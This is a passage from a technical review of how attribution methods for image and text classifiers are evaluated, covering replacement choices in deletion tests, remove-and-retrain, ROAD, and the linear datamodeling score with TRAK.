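Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information while keeping the input close to the model's training data. They measured information removal by how far the model's logits fell, and closeness by the distance between the model's internal representations of the altered image and the nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

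Insertion's rankings of attribution methods on ResNet-50 stayed much the same across replacements, which at first suggested that insertion avoided the problem. However, Picard and colleagues marked the steps in which 80% of the area under each curve accumulates, a cut-off they chose, and checked how unusual the images at those steps were. They report that the insertion images were far out of distribution, while the deletion images were fairly close to the training data. This difference partly follows from the shape of the curves. Under a good pixel ranking, most of the deletion area comes from the first steps, when the image is nearly intact, while the insertion area comes from almost every step, including many at which most of the image is still missing. Insertion may rank methods consistently because it gives higher scores to those that make the image recognizable soonest.

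One option is to fill the gap with something realistic. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) avoided visible artefacts by using a simple inpainting algorithm, which fills a hole from its surroundings. Integrated gradients still produced the steepest initial drop and then stalled. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network.

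Better inpainting creates a different problem, because it can restore the evidence that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heat map marks the snow, the tester removes it, and the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct heat map gets a poor score. Picard and colleagues also show a diffusion model reconstructing images with the same content from two very different masks, one of them random, so both masks get the same deletion score. The test then depends on what the inpainting model can reconstruct as well as on what the classifier uses.

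Their own proposal is to compute a separate replacement image for each classifier. Plain colours look empty to people, but when they gave ResNet-50 images made up entirely of a standard replacement, it confidently assigned classes to most of them. So they search for an image that makes every activation in the network's second-to-last layer zero:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \left\| f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|^2$$

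Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns spatial frequencies into an image. The search fixes the strength $r$ of each frequency at its dataset average and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, so the result looks somewhat like a photograph. This replacement removed more information than existing replacements at the same distance from the training data.

This method improves on that trade-off, but it doesn't settle which ranking is correct. An image that produces no activation as a whole can still have parts that would produce some on their own. In the two-feature model, the replacements $(-0.2, 0.6)$ and $(0.3, -0.9)$ both give an output of exactly zero, but the first produces drops of 2.1 and 0.6, while the second produces drops of 0.6 and 2.1. A real network's second-to-last layer imposes many more conditions than one output does, but still far fewer than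 there are pixels. The method also gives each model its own replacement, which complicates comparisons between models.

### Training the model to expect gaps

Developers can also make a replacement familiar to the model, rather than look for one that already is. Hase and colleagues first compared five ways of removing words, using the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random words each way and measured the models' remaining accuracy, assuming that less familiar inputs cause more errors.

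Substituting the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed words worked best. Setting a word's internal vector to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Filling the gaps with words predicted by a language model, and averaging over the possibilities, was regularly more than 10 points below the best. The filled-in sentences should look the most natural, so this last result suggests that accuracy depends on more than how familiar the input is to the model. The predicted words may have pointed to the wrong label.

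Hase and colleagues then added a masked copy of every text to the training data, with 50% to 95% of the words removed and the original label kept. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacements almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. A model trained this way learns how often each label goes with the few words that remain, which is close to what people mean by removing the other words.

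Scores often got worse with the retrained models. Random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best, reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on a set of yes-or-no questions with ordinary models, but only 31.6 with the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the metric easy to optimize, because it takes little to push a model's confidence on them to 0 or 1. The ranking of the methods also changed. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Anchors, a method that looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction, beat LIME on sufficiency with ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) but lost with the retrained ones (31.0 against 27.1).

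The main drawback of this remedy is that someone has to apply it before the model is finished. An auditor who receives a trained model would have to change it to use the remedy, and would then be explaining a different model. The remedy also doesn't help against a developer who has deliberately built a model to detect masked inputs.

### Dropping patches from an image

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so the tester can leave some out instead of choosing a colour to replace them. Jain and colleagues found that this greatly reduces missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked photographs that transformers still classify correctly after dropping the masked tokens, while ResNet-50 assigns the same photographs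 to plausible but wrong classes.

The benefit comes from dropping the tokens, so a transformer doesn't get it when the tester paints over pixels instead. Picard and colleagues painted over pixels and found that deletion was as unreliable on a transformer as on ResNet-50, and that insertion was less stable. Dropping also works only for whole patches, so it can't test a heat map's finer detail, and it isn't available for networks like ResNet-50. In text, the closest equivalent is blocking attention to the removed words, which leaves the other words in their places. Cutting words out of the sentence did up to 4.7 points worse in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

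### Combining several tests

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) addresses the contradictory rankings by combining the two removal orders. Its measure, symmetric relevance gain, is the area between the two curves. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels any damage that depends only on how many pixels the tester has replaced, since both curves contain it equally. Damage that depends on the pixels' locations remains, for example when scattered dots have a different effect from one large hole.

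The combined score doesn't resolve the linear example either. If a method ranks feature 1 first, the two curves differ only at the middle step, where the gain is 0.3 with zeros and −0.7 with the means. Blücher and colleagues found that the score ranked six attribution methods more consistently. But when Picard and colleagues repeated the test with twelve methods and ten replacements, they found it as unstable as deletion or insertion alone. They suggest that the original test included only replacements that remove little information. The combined score also needs about twice the computation, because it takes two curves per heat map.

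Another option is to use many replacements and average the ranks, as Wickstrøm and colleagues propose. On MNIST, saliency ranked best with uniform noise but had the worst average rank over their 18 settings. Across all four datasets, the average ranks were 0.29 for layer-wise relevance propagation, 0.31 for Kernel SHAP and 0.41 for saliency, on a scale where 0 is best. The standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so the first two are practically tied. Averaging makes it harder to pick a flattering setting, but every evaluation must run 18 times, and someone still has to choose the list of settings. A list with three kinds of noise and one kind of blurring gives noise three times the weight of blurring. Averaging also combines answers to different questions, which is sensible only if the user has no particular comparison in mind.

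### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid large holes by shifting every pixel one brightness level out of 255, up or down, whichever increases the network's error. They then undo the shifts in the order given by the heat map. A good heat map should restore the prediction quickly. The altered image looks identical to the original. With this method, 97% of the steps moved the output in the expected direction or left it unchanged, compared with 65% for deletion.

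The test also ranked a random map last and an edge detector second to last, as it should, in all 15 combinations of dataset and network. Deletion ranked the random map last in only two. The test's rankings agreed somewhat better across combinations, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.47 against 0.24 for deletion.

SmoothGrad came first and the plain gradient second, but the test may favour them because the network is nearly linear for changes this small. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the error at pixel $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift, undoing the shift at that pixel reduces the error by about $\varepsilon|g_i|$. The best order for undoing the shifts is therefore roughly the order of the gradient's absolute values. The plain gradient came last of the 14 methods on insertion from a blurred image.

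The test by Nieradzik and colleagues measures sensitivity to tiny changes, not how much the prediction relies on each part of the image. The altered images are also probably out of distribution. Their colours are almost unchanged, but the changes form a pattern designed to mislead the network, and ordinary photographs rarely contain such patterns.

### Keeping the same number of words

A test on a language model can also leave two methods with different amounts of text. Some recent tests avoid a hard cut-off by treating each attribution score as a probability: a word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the random trials, and the test sets its vector to zero in the rest. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words, and so gets a better sufficiency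 score whether or not they are the right words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, the method by Shrikumar and colleagues, kept 20. The random scores got the better sufficiency score, 0.132 against 0.087.

Huang and Chan fix the expected share of words at a target $\pi$ by raising every score to a power $\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

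Suppose a method gives the words *like, movie, this, I* scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, so it keeps 0.85 words on average. With $\alpha = ½$, the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and it keeps 1.5 words on average. A second method that originally gave this second set of scores would now get the same result as the first, as it should if the two methods' scores differed only in overall level.

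After this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both language models tested, but they still beat at least two attribution methods on comprehensiveness on each model. On sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words were kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods misrank the top words or the models need more context to do the task.

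The correction has three drawbacks. It changes the relative sizes of the scores, so it no longer tests the method's original scores. It equalizes the number of words but not the amount of information, since "not" and "the" each count once. It also still removes words by setting their vectors to zero, which Hase and colleagues found to be one of the most disruptive replacements.

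## Removing features and retraining the model

Hase and colleagues trained each model once to expect gaps. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) instead trains new models for every attribution method and every amount of removal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced it for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
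2. Run the attribution method on every training image and every test image, and rank the pixels of each.
3. In every image, replace a chosen fraction of the pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, with the average colour.
4. Train a new classifier of the same design from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
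5. Repeat for other fractions, and compare the accuracies with those after random removal.

An attribution method scores better when the new classifier is less accurate, because this means the pixels the method ranked highest carried information that the classifier could not get from the remaining pixels.

Retraining should separate the two possible causes of a fall in accuracy: lost information and unfamiliar images. A model treats a grey pixel as uninformative only if it has learned to do so, and the new classifiers can learn this from the altered training images.

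A ResNet-50 classifier gets 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs right. When Hooker and colleagues greyed out a random 90% of the pixels, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on such images reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost without retraining reflect the loss of information that a new network needed.

### Most methods lost to random removal

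Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), removing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better attribution method. They built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

They used two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges. Here are some of the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

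| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
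| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

The three basic methods were the gradient, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They did no better than random removal on any of the three datasets, except that guided backpropagation had a small lead when 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies of each image, didn't help much either, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by a wide margin on all three datasets.

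These two best-performing methods are nearly the same. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients $g$ over the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes their variance. Since $\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \text{Var}(g) + (\mathbb{E}[g])^2$, the two results are nearly equal when the average gradient is close to zero, and Hooker and colleagues found that it often is.

The basic methods fail partly because their scores are signed. A signed ranking puts pixels with large negative scores at the bottom, though the model may depend on them heavily. Squaring the scores first moves these pixels to the top, and with this change the basic methods did slightly better than random. Most of the best methods' lead remains unexplained. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the best methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, but left the reason for later research.

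The last column of the table is a reason for caution about the winners. When the test kept each method's top 10% of pixels, SmoothGrad-Squared did about as well as random pixels and VarGrad did worse, while guided backpropagation and integrated gradients came first. Hooker and colleagues thought this second test distinguished poorly between methods because most had similar scores. But the reversal resembles the one Tomsett and colleagues found without retraining, so retraining alone doesn't make the two removal orders agree.

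### The retrained model is a different model

A heat map is supposed to explain one particular model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of other models, retrained on the altered data. One of the NeurIPS reviews of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raised this problem before publication, using a test case of handwritten digits with a decoy patch in the corner. Suppose the shade of the patch gives away the digit and the classifier uses only the patch. A correct heat map marks the patch. When the tester greys out the patch and retrains, the new classifier learns to classify by the digit itself and accuracy hardly changes, so the correct heat map gets a bad score.

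Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls well below the random control, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels carried the same information.

This reply covers the decoy case, where the bad score would simply be inconclusive. I don't think it fully protects the good scores, though.

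If a heat map marks both the patch and the digit, both are removed, and the retrained classifier has nothing to predict the label from. The heat map then gets the best possible score, even though the original classifier never used the digit.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) accept the objection in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They say that retraining evaluates an attribution method on a model architecture, not on a specific trained model, and report confidence intervals over five training runs to show how much individual models might vary.

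### Redundant evidence and recursive ROAR

Redundancy is a problem even without a decoy. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great" alone. If "great" is masked, a new model can still learn the sentiment from "liked". Hooker and colleagues concede that in an either-or model a random ranking can beat the best possible one. They suggest recomputing the attributions after each retraining, but they did not do this at their scale and argued that deep networks don't need it.

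Madsen and colleagues did this for text and called the procedure recursive ROAR. They mask the top 10% of words, retrain, and run the attribution method on the retrained model. They then mask the next 10% according to the new scores, keeping the earlier masks in place, and repeat. In the film review, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method ranks that word highly and the next round masks it.

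The summary score is the area between the method's accuracy curve and the random curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked. A method that does no better than random scores 0%, and one that removes all the information at the first step would score 100%.

The experiments covered four attribution methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an older recurrent network. On medical records that average over 2,000 words and contain a lot of repetition, plain ROAR found no evidence that the gradient was faithful for detecting diabetes. Recursive ROAR gave the gradient a faithfulness score of 57% on the recurrent network and 58% on RoBERTa. No method was best on every dataset and model. On a dataset of sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored −14% on the recurrent network and 57% on RoBERTa, so a result for one architecture is weak evidence about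 another.

Masking 10% of the words at a time can still leave redundant words unmasked, or use several masks on words that carry the same information. On a question-answering task that requires combining three facts, masking about 30 words at once, chosen by gradient score, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 65%. Masking ten words one at a time, with retraining and re-ranking after each, lowered it to 30%. However, this procedure tests the original model less directly, because every ranking after the first explains a retrained model.

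### When the outline gives away the class

Retraining lets the new model learn from the shape of the removed region, even if the region's contents are gone. The plain deletion test doesn't have this problem.

Take images of four pixels in a row, with one bright object on a background of zeros. The class is "left" if the object is in the first two positions and "right" otherwise, and all four positions are equally common. A perfect attribution method marks the object, and the tester replaces it with 5, a value that no original pixel has:

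| Original image | Class | Object replaced by 5 | Mask alone | Object replaced by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 0 0 0 | left | 5 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 7 0 0 | left | 0 5 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 8 0 | right | 0 0 5 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 6 | right | 0 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |

The mask column marks each removed pixel with a 1 and contains no pixel values, but it is still enough to identify the class every time. A classifier retrained on images with the removed pixels set to 5 therefore reaches 100% accuracy, which gives a perfect attribution the worst possible ROAR score. If the tester sets the removed pixels to 0 instead, every image is blank and accuracy is 50%, the best possible score.

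Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second and is the information the mask would still add after someone has seen the altered image.

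In the example, the mask provides the full one bit of information about the class, and the remaining pixels provide none. Using 5 as the replacement makes the mask visible in the altered image, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Using 0 hides the mask, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Real heat maps leak a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10 images, and for one version of integrated gradients it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to identify which pixels the tester had replaced with the average colour, and it made almost no mistakes.

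The leak can also raise a bad method's score. If the test keeps the top-ranked pixels, a fake method could start removing pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The retrained classifier would predict the class from the mask, and the fake method would get a perfect score.

A similar problem arises with text because testers usually compute attributions for the correct label. Madsen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which "and" is weak evidence of a positive review, and the attribution method marks it only in positive reviews. After masking, any review that still contains "and" must be negative. They argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful. That is plausible for tests that remove the top-ranked words, but not for tests that keep them.

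### Remove and debias

Rong and colleagues propose to hide the mask by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values become unknowns, and the tester solves all the equations together. Adding a little random noise makes it harder for a network to recognize filled-in pixels by their exact relationship to their neighbours. The researchers call this method noisy linear imputation. Their full test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), involves no retraining.

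They justify skipping it by comparing how different versions of the test rank eight attribution methods. The numbers below are rank correlations between two versions:

| Versions compared | CIFAR-10, average colour | CIFAR-10, imputation | Food-101, average colour | Food-101, imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
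| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With imputation, retraining barely changes the ranking on either dataset, so ROAD skips it. Evaluating integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also avoids the objection about different models because it tests the original classifier.

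The evidence that the two removal orders agree is weaker. The improvement is large on CIFAR-10, but on Food-101 the correlation without retraining, as in ROAD, fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the Food-101 curves lie so close together that small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones. Agreement is also limited evidence of validity, because two tests with the same bias will agree.

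### Why blurry heat maps score well

Two of the NeurIPS reviewers had asked whether ROAR might treat coarse heat maps differently from fine ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; since revised) found that it does.

They first compared two ways of removing random pixels from the bird photographs of CUB-200, either scattered across the image or in a single rectangle. Neither method took the model or the image's content into account. With 30% of the pixels removed, retrained classifiers reached 72.7% accuracy after scattered removal and 43.8% after the rectangle. With 70% removed, they reached 67.7% and 17.1%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can recover much of what is missing when the gaps are scattered, but not when they form one large hole.

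This changes what "better than random" means in the original experiments, where the random control removed scattered pixels. A method that removes compact regions would beat that control even if it chose their locations arbitrarily. Shape probably doesn't explain the whole result. On Birdsnap, removing 10% of the pixels by VarGrad scores based on guided backpropagation cut accuracy from 66.7% to 38.6%, whereas removing a random rectangle of that size left classifiers on CUB-200 with 65.9%. This comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ, but it suggests that the methods that beat the random control do find relevant regions. A random control that removes regions of the same shape would show how much of their advantage comes from shape.

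Song and colleagues then blurred existing heat maps before ranking the pixels, either with a Gaussian filter or by giving each pixel the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They tested six main attribution methods on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Blurring usually lowered the retrained model's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, with the largest gains on CUB-200. Results for Grad-CAM were mixed, probably because its heat maps are already coarse.

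Their argument that this is a fault uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let $Z$ be the model and attribution method behind a heat map $A$, let $\tilde A$ be the blurred heat map, and let $X$ be the image. The blurring uses only $A$, so

$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

The same limit applies to anything the tester makes from the image and the blurred heat map, including the mask and the altered image. So a blurred heat map can get a better ROAR score than the original while containing no more information about the model, and possibly less.

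The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that the blurred heat map is a worse attribution, because blurring can remove information and still make the scores more accurate. Suppose the true scores of four neighbouring pixels are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and a noisy method returns 3, 0.5, 1 and −1, which ranks the third pixel above the second. Averaging the scores in pairs gives 1.75, 1.75, 0 and 0. The method's four scores can't be recovered from these averages, but the averages are closer to the true scores and no longer rank an unimportant pixel above an important one. Some of the improvement from blurring could therefore be real. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias, because they contain no information about the model that blurring could have cleaned up.

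Song and colleagues also measured the blurriness of each mask by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is low for a blurry mask. Across attribution methods without added blurring, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed. A ROAR ranking on these datasets is therefore almost a ranking by smoothness. Smoother methods might also be more faithful, so the correlation can't show whether smoothness or faithfulness explains the ROAR results.

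ROAD doesn't remove the bias. Blurring also lowered accuracy in most of the ROAD comparisons on the same three datasets. This is expected, because ROAD fills gaps by interpolation. On CIFAR-10, directly neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so interpolation restores an isolated pixel almost completely but leaves the middle of a large hole blurred. Hiding the outline from a new classifier doesn't change this difference.

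Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to ROAR and ROAD scores, but they don't advise against using either method. Their experiments cover only images, and the bias may take another form in text, where neighbouring words are rarely interchangeable.

### The question ROAR answers

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data that show quite precisely what it measures. Each example has 16 features,

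$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain $z$. All 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$, which is much larger than the signal, and each has a little noise $\epsilon$ of its own.

They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held steady until all 12 (75% of the features) were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

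But the original model does use the 12 features. Its weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 + 0.01}$$

For an uninformative feature, the first term is zero but the second generally isn't. The model uses these features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other features. Removing them therefore damages its predictions, and the test without retraining correctly detects this. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

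Madsen and colleagues used the same data and ranked the features by the linear model's weights. Plain ROAR scored this ranking below the ideal one, although the weights describe the model exactly. Recursive ROAR scored it as ideal, but only after re-ranking the features with the weights of the retrained models.

ROAR therefore tests the data, by measuring how well a new network of the same design can still learn the task after someone erases what a heat map marks. This is the right test for a hospital that wants to remove scanner markings from its X-rays before training a diagnostic model, because the hospital cares about the model it will train rather than an earlier one. Even the leak through the outline is a real finding in this case, since the new model could learn from the outline too.

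## Scoring training-data attribution with the linear datamodeling score

Retraining is a better test of scores for training examples than of heat maps, because these scores predict how a model retrained without those examples would differ. The direct test is leave-one-out, which means retraining without a single example, but testers usually leave out a random half of the training set, retrain, and check whether the scores predict the result.

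### Why testers don't delete one example at a time

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) rejects leave-one-out retraining as ground truth because it takes too much computation. Much of that computation would go into averaging out the randomness of training. The random seed, which sets a run's starting weights and the order of its examples, usually affects the trained model far more than removing one photograph from 50,000 does.

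In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained small ResNet-9 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half. Their results give a rough estimate of the seed's effect. For the median test image, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance in the output as the choice of half did.

Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 training images affect this output, each by the same amount $e$, and that the rest have no effect. A random half includes each of the 500 with probability ½, so the choice of half causes a variance of $500 \times e^2/4 = 125e^2$. The seed then causes a variance of about $429e^2$, which is a standard deviation of about $21e$. The noise in one training run is therefore about 21 times the effect of deleting one image. To measure that effect with a standard error of half its size, a tester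 would have to train about 3,400 networks with the image and another 3,400 without it. (This assumes that the seed matters as much on the full dataset as on half of it.)

Leaving out half the data changes the output much more than leaving out one image does. Each retrained network also provides some evidence about every training example, and the tester can run it on as many test images as needed.

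### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the results of retraining as data for a regression. For one test image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, for instance half of it.
2. Train a network on the subset and record its output on the test image. They used the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.
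3. Repeat this for many subsets.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the margin from the list of included examples:

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The fitted function is a datamodel, and its coefficients $\theta_i$ are attribution scores. The fit also penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to zero. A fit to 300,000 networks without the penalty had a larger error than a fit to 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

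Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on halves of CIFAR-10, at 17 seconds each. On new random halves, the predicted margins correlated at more than 0.99 with the average margins of 100 networks. Part of this correlation comes from pooling many test images, since some have large margins whichever half the network is trained on. However, the relationship was also close to linear for the individual images they plotted.

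A datamodel predicts the average result of a training procedure, not the behavior of a particular network. The objection that ROAR evaluates a different model therefore doesn't apply here if the user wants to know about the procedure. A datamodel only partly explains a single deployed network.

### How to compute the score

Park and colleagues turned the same prediction task into a test for any attribution method, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

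1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on a test example $x$, called the query.
3. Run the attribution method on the query to get a score $a_i$ for every training example, and add up the scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the averaged outputs.
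5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other queries, using the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

For one query, the formula is

$$\text{LDS}(a, x) = \rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} a_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\bar f(x; S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

where $\bar f(x; S_j)$ is the average output of the models trained on $S_j$. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the training set, with five models per subset and 2,000 queries. That means 500 retrained models, which serve for every query and every attribution method.

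Suppose there are four training examples with scores of 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the tester retrains on four subsets of two examples each:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Retrained output | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| {2, 4} | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| {3, 4} | 0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. Spearman's formula uses the sum of the squared differences, which is 2:

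$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

If the first example's score were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the order of the examples would stay the same, but the sums would be 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the LDS would be 1.

When the subsets are all the same size, however, LDS can't detect an error that shifts every score by the same amount. Subtracting 0.6 from every score gives −0.1, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.3, so every example now seems to work against the output. The LDS is still 0.8, because each subset's sum falls by 1.2. LDS therefore tests whether one example raises the output more than another, but not whether either raises it at all.

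Four subsets are far too few. Of the 24 possible orders, four have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the outputs, so random scores would reach 0.8 one time in six. With 100 subsets, random scores on a single query give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Averaging over queries reduces the standard deviation, but by less than if the measurements were independent, because all the queries share the same retrained models.

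### TRAK

Datamodels do well on LDS, as expected of a regression fitted to the same quantity, but they require too many retrained models for most uses. Park and colleagues proposed a much faster method, called TRAK. It approximates the network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients, and uses random projections to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers. It then applies a known approximation for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression:

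$$a = \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top Q$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the compressed gradient for the query, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients for the training examples. The diagonal matrix $Q$ contains one minus the probability that the model gives to each training example's correct label, so examples that the model already fits well get low scores. TRAK averages these quantities over several trained models. Finally, it moves every score towards zero by a fixed threshold and sets scores smaller than the threshold in magnitude to zero.

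TRAK came close to the LDS of datamodels using less than a hundredth of the computation on average. With 100 models, its LDS on CIFAR-10 was about 0.355. But its scores for individual training images agreed only weakly with those of the datamodels, with a rank correlation of 0.26 among images to which the datamodel gave a nonzero coefficient. Noise in both sets of scores lowers this correlation, but two methods can still have a similar LDS and disagree about which examples matter most.

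*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses where TRAK's errors come from. The formula for deleting an example adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds substantial error, though influential examples still stand out from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can make it unreliable to tell even these apart. The formal results apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, and most neural networks have more.

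### How training noise lowers the score

Let $F(S)$ be the output after training on subset $S$, averaged over all possible seeds. One training run gives $F(S) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the seed noise. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of $F$ between subsets, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / \sigma_F^2$ the noise-to-signal ratio.

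Averaging $R$ seeds per subset leaves a total variance of $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it doesn't change the covariance between the predictions and the outputs. It only makes the denominator of the correlation larger:

$$\rho_R = \frac{\text{Cov}(g, F)}{\sigma_g \sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

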